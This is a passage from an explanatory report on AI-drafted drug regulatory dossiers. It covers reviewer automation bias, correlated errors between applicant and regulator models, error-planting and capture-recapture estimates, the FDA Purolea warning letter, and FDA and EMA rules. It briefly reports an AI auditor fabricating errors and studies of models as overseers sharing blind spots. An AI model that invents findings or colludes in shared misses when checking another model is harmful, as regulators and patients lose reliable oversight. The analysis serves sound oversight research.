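A machine's output affects where people look. Sánchez describes a study in which ten British breast-screening readers examined the same 60 mammograms with and without AI prompts while a device tracked their eyes. For cancers the AI had missed, their median detection rate was 71 percent without prompts and 39 percent with them. The study was small and had an unusually high share of AI errors, but it is the nearest parallel to a safety summary that leaves out a signal. A reviewer who reads such a summary will probably start by looking into the effects it mentions, such as headache and cough.

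Expertise only partly protects people from a model's errors. In another experiment that Sánchez reviews, 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7 to 19.8 percent among the least experienced readers and from 82.3 to 45.5 percent among the most experienced. Jeremy Walsh was therefore partly right to say that FDA's experts notice when Elsa is wrong, but experts will still miss many errors that they would not have made themselves.

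Rare errors are probably harder to catch than common ones, because long runs of correct text give people less reason to check. Biro and colleagues suggest this as a reason for their doctors' misses, since 14 of the 18 drafts had no serious error, but they didn't test it. In a related test, Beck and colleagues made the first three figures either all right or all wrong, and this had no clear effect on how people judged the next seven. But ten figures are a short run, and a reviewer may use a tool for months before it makes a dangerous mistake. Errors were much more common in the experiments. More than a fifth of the drafts that Biro's doctors edited were faulty, as were at least 40 percent of the figures that the crowdworkers checked. Reviewers in practice may therefore miss a larger share of errors than the participants did, though they should encounter far fewer.

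Fluent writing may also make readers less suspicious. People often judge a colleague's care by their prose, and they are more likely to recheck a clumsy paragraph than a model's smooth one. This is plausible, but Sánchez found no study that tested it directly.

The evidence on time pressure is mixed. Beck and colleagues cite research in which people with little time stuck more closely to an AI's suggestion, and in their own experiment, participants who spent longer on the task overlooked fewer errors. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of pathologists, notes that earlier findings conflict and that the effect may depend on the task. The effect is easier to predict for dossiers, because a reviewer with an hour left has time to read the summary but not the source listings behind it.

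### When people do better with a model

Some of the largest trials of AI in medicine have found clear benefits. In a Swedish trial with almost 106,000 women, mammogram readers supported by AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under the usual system of two readers, and their reading workload was 44 percent lower. Cancers found between screenings were no more common in the AI group, so the lower workload did not lead to more missed tumours. Sánchez contrasts this with a trial in which 50 physicians worked through difficult written cases. Those with access to GPT-4 scored 76 percent and those without it scored 74 percent. GPT-4 alone scored 92 percent, so the physicians who had access to it may have trusted it too little.

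Sánchez suggests that the difference depends on how easily people can check the output. A reader can inspect a marked spot on a mammogram in seconds, whereas checking a written diagnosis takes about as much thought as making one. Nobody has tested this explanation directly, but it is a reason to prefer tools that point a reviewer to a page over tools that interpret the page.

Pulling facts out of trial reports is closer to dossier work, and models have helped there too. In *A foundation model for human-AI collaboration in medical literature mining*, two medical researchers extracted details from published trials. With a model's answers in front of them, they were right 85 percent of the time instead of 80 and took 83 seconds per item instead of 114. Two people are too few for firm conclusions. In *Evaluating a Customized Version of ChatGPT for Systematic Review Data Extraction*, extraction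 with the model took less than 14 minutes per study including human review, 22 minutes less than by hand. *Efficacy of a Large Language Model Data Extraction System in Evidence Reviews*, a small randomised trial, found a time saving of about 23 percent that could be due to chance, with no errors in either group.

Human review can also remove most errors when people expect to find them. *For the record*, a review of speech software in healthcare, cites research in which human review cut clinically significant errors in automatically transcribed notes from 63.6 to 7.8 percent. Reviewers have good reason to keep looking when errors are that common.

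Professionals may be less gullible at their own work than in the laboratory. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found that many experiments showing automation bias had used online workers with no stake in the result. In all four studies it found without automation bias, experts did tasks from their own field. In *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a trial with real patients, doctors who had received a chatbot's assessment wrote notes that were hard to tell apart from other doctors' notes, so they were probably not copying it. Drug reviewers are experts with a great deal at stake, which is a reason to expect them to do better than crowdworkers, although Biro's doctors were also experts at a familiar task.

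### The hours that full checking takes

An illustrative calculation shows why people rarely check everything. Suppose that a set of safety summaries contains 3,000 factual statements, and that finding the source of each and comparing the two takes two minutes:

3,000 × 2 minutes = 6,000 minutes = 100 hours

Takeda's writers estimated that drafting the summaries for one IND by hand took about 100 hours, and AutoIND needed less than four. If a company then checked every statement, the whole job would take about as long as before, but most of the work would be checking instead of writing. Hand-written drafts need checking too, but their writers have at least looked up each number once. *Oversight asymmetry in AI-assisted clinical documentation* found the same shift in doctors' online discussions. One doctor had received a well-written AI summary of a hospital stay that listed the patient's medicines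 but didn't explain why they were prescribed, so the reader had to work out the reasons.

Two minutes per statement is a guess, but a reasonable one. Participants in *Bias in the Loop* took about 48 seconds per figure with the table already on the screen. At that rate, 3,000 statements would take 40 hours. At the 83 seconds that the medical researchers needed with a model's help, the same number would take 69 hours. A dossier could take longer, because the checker may first have to find the right page among thousands.

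To save time, a company would do better to spend ten hours checking the 300 statements about deaths, serious adverse events and liver tests than to check a random tenth of all the statements. The random check would also take ten hours, and any particular error would have a 90 percent chance of being missed.

Checkers would miss some errors even if they spent 100 hours. If 30 of the 3,000 statements were wrong and the checkers caught 82 percent of them, as the crowdworkers did with confused digits, about five would remain. If they caught 31 percent, the rate for figures that broke a rule, about 21 would remain. The 100 hours also don't include time to look for facts that the draft leaves out.

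### Links, order of reading and planted errors

Linking each statement to its source should help mainly by making checks faster. *Trusting the Tool* cites research in which explanations of an AI's answer reduced over-reliance when they made the answer easy to check, while other explanations increased it. A link to the exact row of a listing makes checking easy, whereas a paragraph in which the model justifies its answer is the kind of explanation that increased over-reliance. But in *Bias in the Loop*, people missed most of the errors that required understanding to catch, even though the source was on the same screen. Links also don't help people notice what the model left out.

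Reviewers could guard against omissions by looking at the evidence before they read a model's summary. *Trusting the Tool* also cites an experiment in which people relied less on an AI's recommendation when they were asked to decide before seeing it. For a dossier, a reviewer might spend an hour with the tables of deaths, serious adverse events and liver tests, write down the three or four most worrying findings, and then read the summary. The reviewer would notice if the summary left out any of those findings. Using the method for dossiers is a proposal, and it would take up some of the time the summary was supposed to save.

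A related approach is to replace the question "Is anything missing?" with a list of things to look for. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) removed single facts from notes of medical consultations and asked models to find the faulty notes. With ordinary instructions, the models could not reliably tell notes with omissions from complete ones. When a model first listed the facts in the transcript and then looked for each one in the note, it detected only 25 to 37 percent of the notes with omissions, though with few false alarms. People may find omissions easier to catch than models do. Fox and colleagues cite a study in which doctors caught omissions about as often as they caught factual errors.

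None of these remedies tells a company or a regulator how many errors its own people miss. Planting known errors would. Someone adds mistakes to a draft and keeps a secret list, the checkers review the draft as usual, and the share of planted errors they catch gives an estimate of the share of real errors they catch:

real errors remaining ≈ real errors found × planted errors missed ÷ planted errors caught

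Suppose checkers catch 14 of 20 planted errors and find seven real ones along the way. An estimated three real errors remain (7 × 6 ÷ 14), but with only 20 planted errors, the true number remaining could plausibly be anywhere from one to eight. A company would have to remove every planted error before submitting the document. A regulator should plant errors only in copies of old applications.

The method works only if the planted errors resemble real ones, and realistic errors are hard to create. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers to test AI reviewers. The first set was so obvious that the models found nearly all of them. Litvak then made the errors subtler, in part by deleting important sentences, and the best model found 71. No system found seven of the errors, all of which were deletions. A test for safety reviewers should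 likewise include omissions, such as unreported liver injuries, as well as wrong digits.

The amount of text also matters. In *When Auditors Fabricate* (2026), Google's Gemini 3.0 Pro found half of the planted errors when it received one document at a time, but only 2.8 percent when it received a large batch. It also reported errors that were in none of the documents, including a "telepathic squirrel". People are unlikely to invent errors like that, but they do get tired, so a test on a five-page extract would probably overestimate how well they check a 400-page summary.

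## When the applicant and the regulator use similar models

The regulator's check of a dossier adds less protection if its model tends to miss the same errors as the company's.

Novo Nordisk has drafted study reports with versions of Claude, and the FDA's Elsa also ran on Claude from June 2025 until at least early March 2026, when the switch to Gemini began. According to Law360, Elsa first used Claude Sonnet 3.5. For at least nine months, an FDA reviewer could therefore have used Claude to read a report drafted with Claude.

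Nobody has reported a case in which the applicant and the regulator used similar models, or an error that resulted from this. Anthropic's account of Novo Nordisk's work has no date, and neither the applicant nor the regulator publishes which model handled which document. But according to the same account, Novo Nordisk wants to automate the production of entire dossiers, which would give the regulator's model much more machine-written text to review.

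### How shared misses add up

In an invented example, a draft dossier contains 40 material errors. The company's model misses 20 percent of them, so eight remain. The regulator's model also misses 20 percent of errors when tested alone. The number that gets past both depends on how the second model does on the eight errors that the first one missed:

P(both miss) = P(first misses) × P(second misses, given that the first missed)

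If the misses are unrelated, the second model misses 20 percent of the eight:

40 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 1.6 errors

If it misses 60 percent of what the first one missed, three times as many get through:

40 × 0.2 × 0.6 = 4.8 errors

Testing each model separately would not reveal the difference. In the second case, the regulator's model still misses eight of the 40 errors, but the company's model also missed 4.8 of those. To measure this overlap, the regulator would have to run both models on the same documents, but it normally doesn't know which model the company used.

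### How often models err together

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Garg and colleagues compared the errors of more than 350 models. On one set of 14,042 multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. More accurate models agreed more on their wrong answers, even when different companies had made them.

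The 60 percent that Kim and colleagues measured is how often two models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong. The 60 percent in the invented example is the chance that the second model is wrong at all, which is what the formula uses. Exam questions are also very different from dossier work, because they test what a model knows and give it no document to check.

Four 2026 studies give figures that fit the formula better. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 choose the better answer in each of 400 pairs. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models from seven companies whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people.

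The other two studies used longer documents. *Automated data extraction for systematic reviews* (Vivekanantha, Kahlon and colleagues, 2026) had GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro each extract 48 details from eight studies of repeat knee surgery in young people. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) planted 150 errors in 30 documents written by Claude, then had Claude and GPT-5.4 look for them separately.

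The percentages below follow from the published results. Kohli's are averages over all pairs of models, and the second is estimated from the average correlation.

| Task | Second model wrong, overall | Second model wrong when the first was | Main difference from reviewing a dossier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the better answer (Hossain and colleagues) | 8% | 64% | Short texts, with a choice of only two |
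| Judging whether a sentence follows (Kohli) | 32% | About 59% | One or two sentences instead of thousands of pages |
| Extracting study details (Vivekanantha and colleagues) | 15% | 80% | Eight published papers instead of raw trial data |
| Finding planted errors (Song) | 57% | 69% | Computer code, tutorials and talks, in Korean |

In all four studies, the second model was more likely to fail where the first had failed. The size of the effect varied greatly, and the two studies closest to dossier work have the weakest data.

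In the knee-surgery study, both models fell short on 45 of the same 384 details, compared with about eight expected if their errors were unrelated. But most of the 45 were incomplete answers, such as an average without its range, and both models had the same instructions, which could have led both to leave out the same information if they were vague. The paper's summary states that at least one model was fully correct on 95.1 percent of details, but the counts in the results table add up to 339 of 384, or 88.3 percent.

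Song's overlap is the smallest, partly because GPT-5.4 missed more than half of the errors to begin with, so its miss rate had less room to rise. A program classified each error as found or missed by each model, and nobody checked the classifications by hand.

Kohli's task resembles one part of a safety review, checking whether a source supports a sentence. All nine models were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, when unrelated errors would have produced less than one such item. Kohli converts the overlap into a number of "effective votes":

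effective votes = number of models ÷ (1 + (number of models − 1) × average correlation)

A vote among nine models with an average correlation of 0.39 carries about as much information as a vote among 2.2 unrelated models. Even when all nine agreed, they were wrong 9 percent of the time. Some items were debatable, however, so a model that disagreed with most people wasn't necessarily wrong.

A company or regulator that skips human checks wherever several models agree may miss errors. *How Often Do Large Language Models Agree with Each Other* (Sanlier, Sulaimanov and colleagues, 2026) compared the answers of models from four companies with those of experts, using 91 papers on AI for brain scans. The four models gave the same answer on 910 items. After allowing for differences in wording, 43 of those answers, or 4.7 percent, disagreed with the experts. On the items that took the most interpretation,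 the models agreed only 21 times and matched the experts' exact answer in eight of those cases. Agreement was a fairly good sign that an answer was correct for simple facts, such as a journal's name, but a poor one for questions of judgement, which matter most in a safety review.

### Is another company's model independent enough?

FDA's move to Gemini means that Elsa no longer uses the same family of models as a company that drafts with Claude. On the evidence from Hossain and colleagues, this may make little difference to the errors they share. The average correlation between errors was 0.42 for leading models from different companies and 0.40 for Gemini models with each other. For two checkers that each miss a share *a* of the errors, a correlation *r* gives:

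P(both miss) = a² + r × a × (1 − a)

In the example with 40 errors and a miss rate of 20 percent, two models from different companies would both miss about 4.3 errors, and two from the same company would both miss about 4.2. If the models' misses were unrelated, both would miss 1.6.

Smaller models with downloadable weights shared far fewer errors with the leading models, with a correlation of 0.07, but they chose the right answer only 66 percent of the time, where guessing would have scored 50 percent. Random guesses would also produce unrelated errors, so a checker has to be accurate as well as different. The leading models seem to become more alike as they improve. Some of the overlap in errors arises because some questions are hard for every model, but Hossain and colleagues found that much of it remained after they allowed for this.

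A different model may help more when the task is to check text the first one wrote. In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) had 37 models solve puzzles, mathematics problems and factual questions and judge each other's answers. Models gained least from checking their own answers and most from checking answers from another model family. Stronger models were more likely to accept a wrong answer if it came from themselves or a closely related model. These tasks have one right answer, or a clear rule for recognising one, while a safety summary can be misleading in many ways.

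Song's experiment found a similar pattern in longer texts. One review by Claude and one by GPT-5.4 together found 85 of the 150 errors, while two reviews by Claude found 64. On the tutorials, the documents most like a report, every arrangement with another company's model scored higher than every arrangement with Claude alone. However, two reviews by GPT-5.4 did almost as well as one by each model, so GPT-5.4 may simply have been the better reviewer. Claude's results also varied from 29 to 56 errors in three attempts, and the comparison uses its best attempt.

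Whether a regulator's model catches an omission probably depends more on which documents it reads than on which company made it. Suppose an applicant's safety summary leaves out two patients with signs of severe liver injury. Claude and Gemini would both miss them if they read only the summary, and either might find them in the laboratory listings. A regulator can choose what its model reads without knowing anything about the applicant's software.

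### Do models prefer model-written text?

A model that checks a dossier might also favour text that resembles its own. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) had nine models mark other models' answers as right or wrong without an answer key. One judge, a large Qwen model, marked 71 percent of a smaller Qwen model's answers right and 67 percent of a Llama model's, although the Llama model was more accurate on a multiple-choice version of the questions (51 percent correct against 41). All nine judges gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the researchers adjusted for the models' accuracy.

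Studies of this kind can mistake good judgement for favouritism. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) points out that a model may prefer its own answers because they are better, especially when its rival is much weaker. Goel and colleagues reduce this problem by controlling for accuracy. Shared errors could also explain their result without any preference for a familiar style, because a judge that has learned a false statement as fact will mark it right when another model makes it.

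Laurito and colleagues (2025) tested preferences for text more directly. They had five models choose between two descriptions of the same product, film or scientific paper, one written by a person and one by a model. Żatuchin (2026) reanalysed the results in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*. The models chose GPT-4's product descriptions 77 to 95 percent of the time, depending on which model was choosing, while human judges chose them 36 percent of the time. For scientific abstracts, the models chose the machine-written version only about 61 percent of the time.

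Żatuchin found no clear sign that models preferred their own text to that of other models, with an estimated difference of 1.9 percentage points and a plausible range from −0.8 to 4.6. If the same holds for dossiers, changing Elsa's model would not remove a preference for machine-written text. But the experiment used models that are now old, and they chose the more appealing of two descriptions, which is very different from checking whether a safety summary is true. A regulator could test for the preference using pairs of summaries with the same facts and errors, one by a medical writer and one by a model, and comparing how many errors its own model reports in each.

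Applicants who know that a model will read their submissions first may also start writing to please it.

### Estimating the errors that nobody found

Comparing the lists of errors two checkers found gives an estimate of how many errors both missed. Takamatsu, Murakami and colleagues (2026) write in *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* that ecologists use this method to count animals, and that software engineers have used it since 1992 to estimate the defects left after an inspection.

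Suppose checker A finds 24 errors and checker B finds 20, and 16 are on both lists. B found 16 of A's 24, or two-thirds. If B finds two-thirds of all errors, then B's 20 must be two-thirds of the total:

estimated total = A's errors × B's errors ÷ shared errors = 24 × 20 ÷ 16 = 30

Together they found 28 different errors (24 + 20 − 16), so an estimated two remain.

The method assumes that B is as likely to find an error that A missed as one that A found. *Estimating the rate of defects under imperfect sampling inspection* (2017) notes that this fails when some defects are easier to detect than others, because both inspectors tend to find the same ones. Suppose the document really contains 40 errors, including ten omissions that neither model can detect. The lists would be the same, so the estimate would still be 30. B would have found half of all the errors but two-thirds of A's, because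 those were easier to detect. Twelve errors would remain instead of the estimated two.

Song's data show how large the mistake can be, because the number of planted errors is known to be 150. Claude found 56, GPT-5.4 found 64, and 35 were on both lists. The formula gives a total of about 102, which would leave about 17 unfound, but the two models had missed 65. A company that relied on the estimate would have believed its document had about a quarter of the undetected errors it really had.

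False alarms, by contrast, raise the estimate, because they lengthen one list without adding to the shared errors. When Takamatsu and colleagues compared simple text searches with a complete index of a computer-checked mathematical proof, false matches made their estimates 14 to 22 percent too high. A person should therefore confirm each reported error before counting it. When both checkers are language models, the estimate is best treated as a minimum. A low estimate is then weak evidence that the document is free of errors, though a high one is a good reason to keep looking. Planting known errors in the document gives a better measure.

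### What a second check still adds

A second model can be worth using even if it misses most of the errors the first one missed. In the example with 40 errors, eight remain after the company's check, and the regulator's model reduces that number to 4.8. The second check also costs very little. Processing all eight knee-surgery studies with both models cost $3.22, and each model took about half an hour.

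Without a model, a tired person with too little time often does the review. Suppose that reviewer alone would catch half of the eight errors, leaving four. If a model reviews the text first and leaves 4.8 errors, and the reviewer still catches half of those, 2.4 are left. The reviewer may look less carefully because a model has already checked the text, but the combination does worse than the reviewer alone only if the reviewer catches fewer than one in six of the remaining errors. This calculation assumes that people and models miss different errors, which is only partly true, since both have trouble spotting omissions.

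People who check the same material can also miss the same errors. Sanlier and colleagues cite an examination of 201 systematic reviews of adverse events, in which two-thirds of the meta-analyses had at least one data extraction error. Researchers usually have two people extract such data separately, so a second human check doesn't guarantee accuracy either.

Checks that don't depend on a language model's judgement are the best complement to model review. A program that looks up references in a database catches a nonexistent one even if its title is plausible, and a program that recalculates percentages, as PROVE does, catches a wrong figure even if the sentence reads smoothly. If four of the eight remaining errors were wrong percentages or nonexistent references, such programs could catch nearly all four. They can also fail, for example because a rule is missing or the database is incomplete,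 but these failures have little to do with the plausible wording that can cause a model to miss an error.

A check that is valuable in only a few cases may look unimpressive in an average score. *Blind to the Pivotal Vote* (2026) argues that the usual measures of independence can also overlook it. For example, a program that searches every patient's blood tests for signs of severe liver injury would add nothing to the review of most dossiers, but in a trial where two patients had those signs, it could be the only check that finds them.

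## Who answers for the text: the rules and the Purolea warning letter

Neither a company nor a regulator can pass legal responsibility for a document to the software that wrote it. In April 2026 FDA applied this principle to a Michigan company that had relied on AI for its manufacturing documents. Most rules for dossiers predate language models. They hold applicants responsible for false statements, but no general American or European rule requires applicants or regulators to mark passages that a model wrote or summarised.

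### What FDA found at Purolea

Purolea Cosmetics Lab made homeopathic drugs, including products for shingles and genital herpes. FDA inspected its factory for three days in October 2025 and sent a warning letter on 2 April 2026, published as FDA's *Purolea Cosmetics Lab* (2026). The company had told inspectors that it used AI agents to help it comply with FDA's regulations. The agents wrote three kinds of document:

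- specifications, which set the limits a drug must meet, for example for strength and purity
- procedures, the written instructions for staff
- master production or control records, the standard recipe and checks for making each batch

FDA cited two regulations about these documents and the production they governed. The first, 21 CFR 211.22(c), requires a drug manufacturer's quality unit to approve or reject every procedure and specification that affects a drug's quality. Purolea had not checked that the AI-written documents were accurate and met the rules. FDA treated this as a violation in itself and did not identify any particular error in the documents.

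The second regulation, 21 CFR 211.100, covers production procedures. FDA cited it because Purolea had sold its drugs without process validation, which is evidence that a manufacturing process reliably makes a product of the right quality. For a skin cream, a company might make several full-size batches and test samples from the top, middle and bottom of each tank. Purolea replied that it had not known about the validation requirement because, in FDA's words, the AI agent "never told you it was required".

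Reading the AI-written documents carefully might not have prevented this. Every page could have been correct while the set lacked a validation plan. To notice the gap, the quality unit would have had to know the regulations already or work through a list of what they require.

AI was probably a small part of what was wrong at Purolea. Inspectors saw insects, filth and leaves in the factory, and a loading door that opened directly from the production area to the outside. The company released products without testing them for microbes. It also failed to test ingredients properly, including some at risk of a contaminant that has caused fatal poisonings. Its quality unit had not reviewed batch records before release, and FDA classed its shingles and herpes products as unapproved new drugs. With these problems, Purolea would very likely have received a warning letter even if people had written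 all its procedures.

Purolea stopped production and promised to stop distribution. FDA still wanted to know how the company would check the products that remained on sale. If Purolea resumes production and uses AI for this work, an authorised person in its quality unit must approve any output. Until the company fixes the violations, FDA may also withhold approval of new drug applications that list it as a manufacturer.

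DLA Piper's *FDA warning letter highlights risks of using AI in drug manufacturing* (2026) describes the Purolea letter as the first time FDA cited a drug manufacturer for relying improperly on AI to meet manufacturing rules. NutraIngredients' *FDA warning letter surrounding herpes products underscores potential misuse of AI* (2026) counts it as the fourth FDA warning letter to mention AI. Both can be right, since a letter can mention AI without citing a drug manufacturer for relying on it. In Eglovitch's *FDA warns firm for inappropriate use of AI in drug manufacturing* (2026), an attorney says the letter does not mean FDA opposes AI. FDA's conditions for restarting production support that view because they allow AI-written documents if a person approves them.

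### How far the reasoning applies to a dossier

Purolea's documents were manufacturing records that the company had not submitted to FDA in an application for approval. The two regulations do not govern safety summaries. But FDA is unlikely to excuse an applicant for leaving out a liver injury on the grounds that a model missed it.

FDA reminded Purolea that it regards contractors as extensions of the manufacturer, and that the manufacturer stays responsible whatever the terms of their contract. An applicant that bought its software from a vendor would likewise have to answer to FDA for a faulty submission, though it might recover money from the vendor.

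The duty to review is harder to transfer. Its closest counterpart is in FDA's rules for laboratory and animal safety studies (21 CFR part 58), which require a quality assurance unit to check that each study's final report reflects the raw data and to sign a statement for the report. That requirement would cover an AI-drafted report on one monkey study, but not a toxicology summary drawn from 60 such reports, like the summaries AutoIND drafted.

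The closest thing to a duty to review the whole dossier is a sentence on FDA's form for marketing applications. The person who signs the form certifies that the data and information in the submission "have been reviewed" and are true and accurate to the best of their knowledge. The form does not specify who should review them or how thoroughly, so an applicant could satisfy it by quickly reading a 400-page summary. By contrast, Purolea had to have a quality unit approve its specifications.

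### FDA's draft guidance and its exception for drafting

FDA's main proposal for AI in drug applications is a January 2025 draft guidance, *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making*. It covers models that produce information or data to support a decision about a drug's safety, effectiveness or quality. FDA received more than 500 submissions with AI components between 2016 and 2023, according to its *Artificial Intelligence for Drug Development*.

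Under the draft, a company should establish a model's credibility, meaning trust based on evidence of how well the model performs, for a particular context of use. The context of use is the model's exact role and scope in answering a question. A model could be credible for sorting routine symptoms into dictionary terms and not for judging whether a drug caused a liver injury. FDA proposes seven steps:

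1. Define the question of interest.
2. Define the context of use.
3. Assess the model risk.
4. Plan how to establish the model's credibility.
5. Carry out the plan.
6. Document the results and any departures from the plan.
7. Decide whether the model is adequate for the context of use.

The amount of evidence depends mainly on the third step, assessing model risk. Sterne Kessler's *FDA issues draft guidance documents on artificial intelligence for medical devices* explains that model risk combines the model's influence on a decision with the consequences of a wrong decision. BioSpace's *FDA’s New AI Guidance Highlights Risks of Technology, Urges Early Sponsor Engagement* describes FDA's example of a trial drug with a life-threatening side effect. A model predicts which patients are at low risk and can go home, while the others stay in hospital for monitoring. The model's influence is high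 because it alone decides, and the consequence of a wrong decision is also high because a high-risk patient could suffer the side effect at home. If doctors also used a blood test to decide, the model's influence would be lower and the company would presumably need less evidence about it.

The same framework would work for a drafting tool. A company could define the question as whether a safety summary mentions every serious liver case, then count the omissions in test summaries before and after a person edits them. But FDA excluded most drafting from the guidance, which doesn't cover AI used for "operational efficiencies" and lists "drafting/writing a regulatory submission" as an example.

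The exclusion applies only to uses that do not affect patient safety, drug quality or the reliability of study results. This could mean that drafting is normally exempt, or that a drafting tool is exempt only if its mistakes could not affect patients. The second reading fits the wording better, but it would bring nearly every tool for writing safety summaries into scope, and drafting would then be a poor example of an exempt use for FDA to have chosen. The invented cases in this table illustrate the difficulty.

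| Use of a model | Probably within the guidance? |
|---|---|
| Correcting grammar in a finished summary | No |
| Putting the numbers from a finished table into sentences | Probably not |
| Choosing which adverse events the safety summary discusses | Unclear |
| Deciding which patients meet the criteria for serious liver injury | Yes |

The third use is where a model could most easily lose a safety signal without changing any data. FDA encourages companies to ask early if they are unsure whether a use is in scope, but a company that thinks of its tool as a faster way to write may never ask.

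The guidance has no legal force yet and would have little even if FDA finalised it. In June 2026 FDA still labelled it a draft and "Not for implementation", and no final version or replacement seems to have appeared since. Final guidance would only make recommendations, and companies could use another approach that met the law. In July 2026 FDA's drug centre added a document on software assurance for AI-based systems in drug manufacturing and clinical investigations to its plans for the year, according to *CDER plans new guidance on AI, electronic safety report submissions, and more* (Eglovitch, 2026). That document may cover systems that process trial data, but its announced topic does not include drafting dossiers.

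### The joint principles and Europe's Annex 22

EMA's *Guiding principles of good AI practice in drug development* (2026) lists ten short principles that FDA and EMA agreed on in January 2026. They cover AI that generates or analyses evidence about a drug, so they probably don't cover a tool that only writes up finished results either. Several repeat ideas from FDA's draft, such as defining a clear context of use and testing more where the risk is higher.

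The eighth principle calls for assessments of "the complete system including human-AI interactions", which would improve on most published tests of drafting tools. For AutoIND, this would mean scoring the summaries after Takeda's writers had corrected them, as well as the raw drafts. The sixth principle calls for traceable records of data sources, processing steps and analytical decisions. The tenth is that users and patients should get plain information about an AI system's purpose, performance and limits. This disclosure concerns the system in general, so a company could follow the principle without marking any passage in a dossier as AI-drafted.

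*FDA and EMA provide guiding principles for AI in drug development* (Bleifer, 2026) notes that the principles are not formal guidance for industry. They also contain no test methods or acceptable error rates. For now, they mainly show companies what both regulators are likely to ask for later.

The European Union has gone further for manufacturing. On 7 July 2025 the European Commission opened a consultation on Annex 22, an AI annex to its guide to good manufacturing practice (GMP), according to RAPS's *European Commission proposes on updated GMP guidelines for AI*. The draft would allow AI in critical uses only if the model no longer learns after testing and always gives the same output for the same input. A program that inspects tablets for cracks could meet both conditions, but language models usually fail the second because they pick words partly at random. The draft therefore said that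 companies should not use generative AI in critical GMP applications. They could use it for less critical work if qualified staff took responsibility for the output, according to Drapeau's *Europe Tried to Ban Generative AI From Critical GMP* (2026).

Drapeau also explains why language models would struggle with the draft's testing requirements. A company has to show that the test data were not in the training data, but a buyer of a commercial model rarely knows what text the developer trained it on. The draft also relies on explanations of how a model reached a result and on confidence scores. A language model can write a convincing explanation unrelated to how it produced the answer, and its probabilities measure how likely the wording is, not how likely the statement is to be true.

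ISPE, a professional society for pharmaceutical engineers, objected that the restriction would hold back innovation. It wanted companies to be allowed to use generative AI in critical applications if they evaluated it rigorously and justified its use based on the risks. EMA received about 1,300 comments on the draft. In February, EMA (2026) told industry representatives that it expected to publish a revised version by the end of the year.

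EMA has been reconsidering the restriction. The consultation suggested support for allowing generative AI, according to *Good manufacturing practice*, EMA's page for a workshop it held on 30 June and 1 July 2026. EMA asked experts how reliably guardrails could stop a model from fabricating data, and what should happen when a guardrail fails. It also asked whether there are critical decisions for which no combination of guardrails and human oversight is enough. Drapeau thought in August that the ban might not survive.

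Annex 22 would not cover a safety summary even if the ban remained. A company could bar a language model from critical decisions in its factory and still use the same model to decide which side effects to emphasise in the dossier. That seems backwards if the aim is to protect patients, although a bad batch can reach patients the same week, while several people will read the dossier before anyone can buy the drug.

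European rules for the dossier may follow. In June, EMA (2026) described plans for guidance on AI in clinical development, to be completed in 2027. Participants discussed whether the guidance should cover both trial applications and marketing applications. EMA also plans to consult in spring 2027 on guidance for safety monitoring. The proposed EU Biotech Act would require EMA to write guidance on AI for several areas, including procedures for authorising medicines.

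### What already binds applicants

The older laws apply to a false statement whether a person or a model wrote it. In the United States, a company official signs the application form, which carries a warning that a wilfully false statement is a crime under 18 U.S.C. 1001. The maximum sentence is five years in prison. The form for a first trial in people carries a similar warning.

Because this crime must be committed "wilfully", an employee who checks a draft and honestly misses a reference invented by a language model has not committed it. An official who certifies that people have reviewed the submission, knowing that nobody has, is in a much worse position, because the certificate itself is false. An official who signs without asking falls between the two. Prosecutors can sometimes prove knowledge by showing that a person deliberately avoided learning the truth, but relying on colleagues'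 work, as busy officials routinely do, would not be enough on its own.

FDA can act without proving a crime. It may refuse or withdraw approval if an application contains an untrue statement of a material fact. Under its 1991 Application Integrity Policy, which followed a scandal over bribes and false data in generic drug applications, it can also suspend scientific review of a company's applications until the company has investigated and corrected the problem. FDA treats a pattern of errors as grounds for suspension even if negligence or inadequate procedures caused them. An applicant that kept submitting invented references because nobody checked its model's output would fit that description well, though an applicant that missed one reference probably would not.

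FDA's definition of an untrue statement also includes omitting a fact, but it will often be hard to apply to the omissions that models make. In the invented liver trial, the applicant could reply that it gave FDA every fact, because the two patients are in the laboratory listings. FDA could act more easily on a false number in the summary than on an accurate but misleading summary, even though the misleading summary may be more dangerous.

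The EU's 2001 medicines directive requires qualified experts to draw up and sign the detailed summaries, and to attach a short account of their qualifications. It is debatable whether an expert who edits a model's draft has "drawn up" the summary, but signing it makes the expert answerable for it either way. For medicines with an EU-wide authorisation, the European Commission can also fine a company up to 5 percent of its annual EU turnover for serious breaches, including incomplete or inaccurate information in the application.

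American patients can sue a drug company for failing to warn them of a danger. But in *Buckman v. Plaintiffs' Legal Committee* (2001), a case about bone screws, the US Supreme Court held that patients could not sue simply because someone had deceived FDA. FDA is therefore mostly responsible for policing false submissions.

### What binds the agencies

In April 2025 the White House budget office issued a memorandum, M-25-21, that sets requirements for federal agencies' use of "high-impact" AI. A use is high-impact if the AI's output is a principal basis for a decision with a significant effect on people's rights or safety. The agency then has to test the system before use, assess its likely effects, monitor it, train the people who operate it and provide human oversight. If it cannot meet the requirements, it has to stop using the system or obtain a waiver. Agencies had a year to comply.

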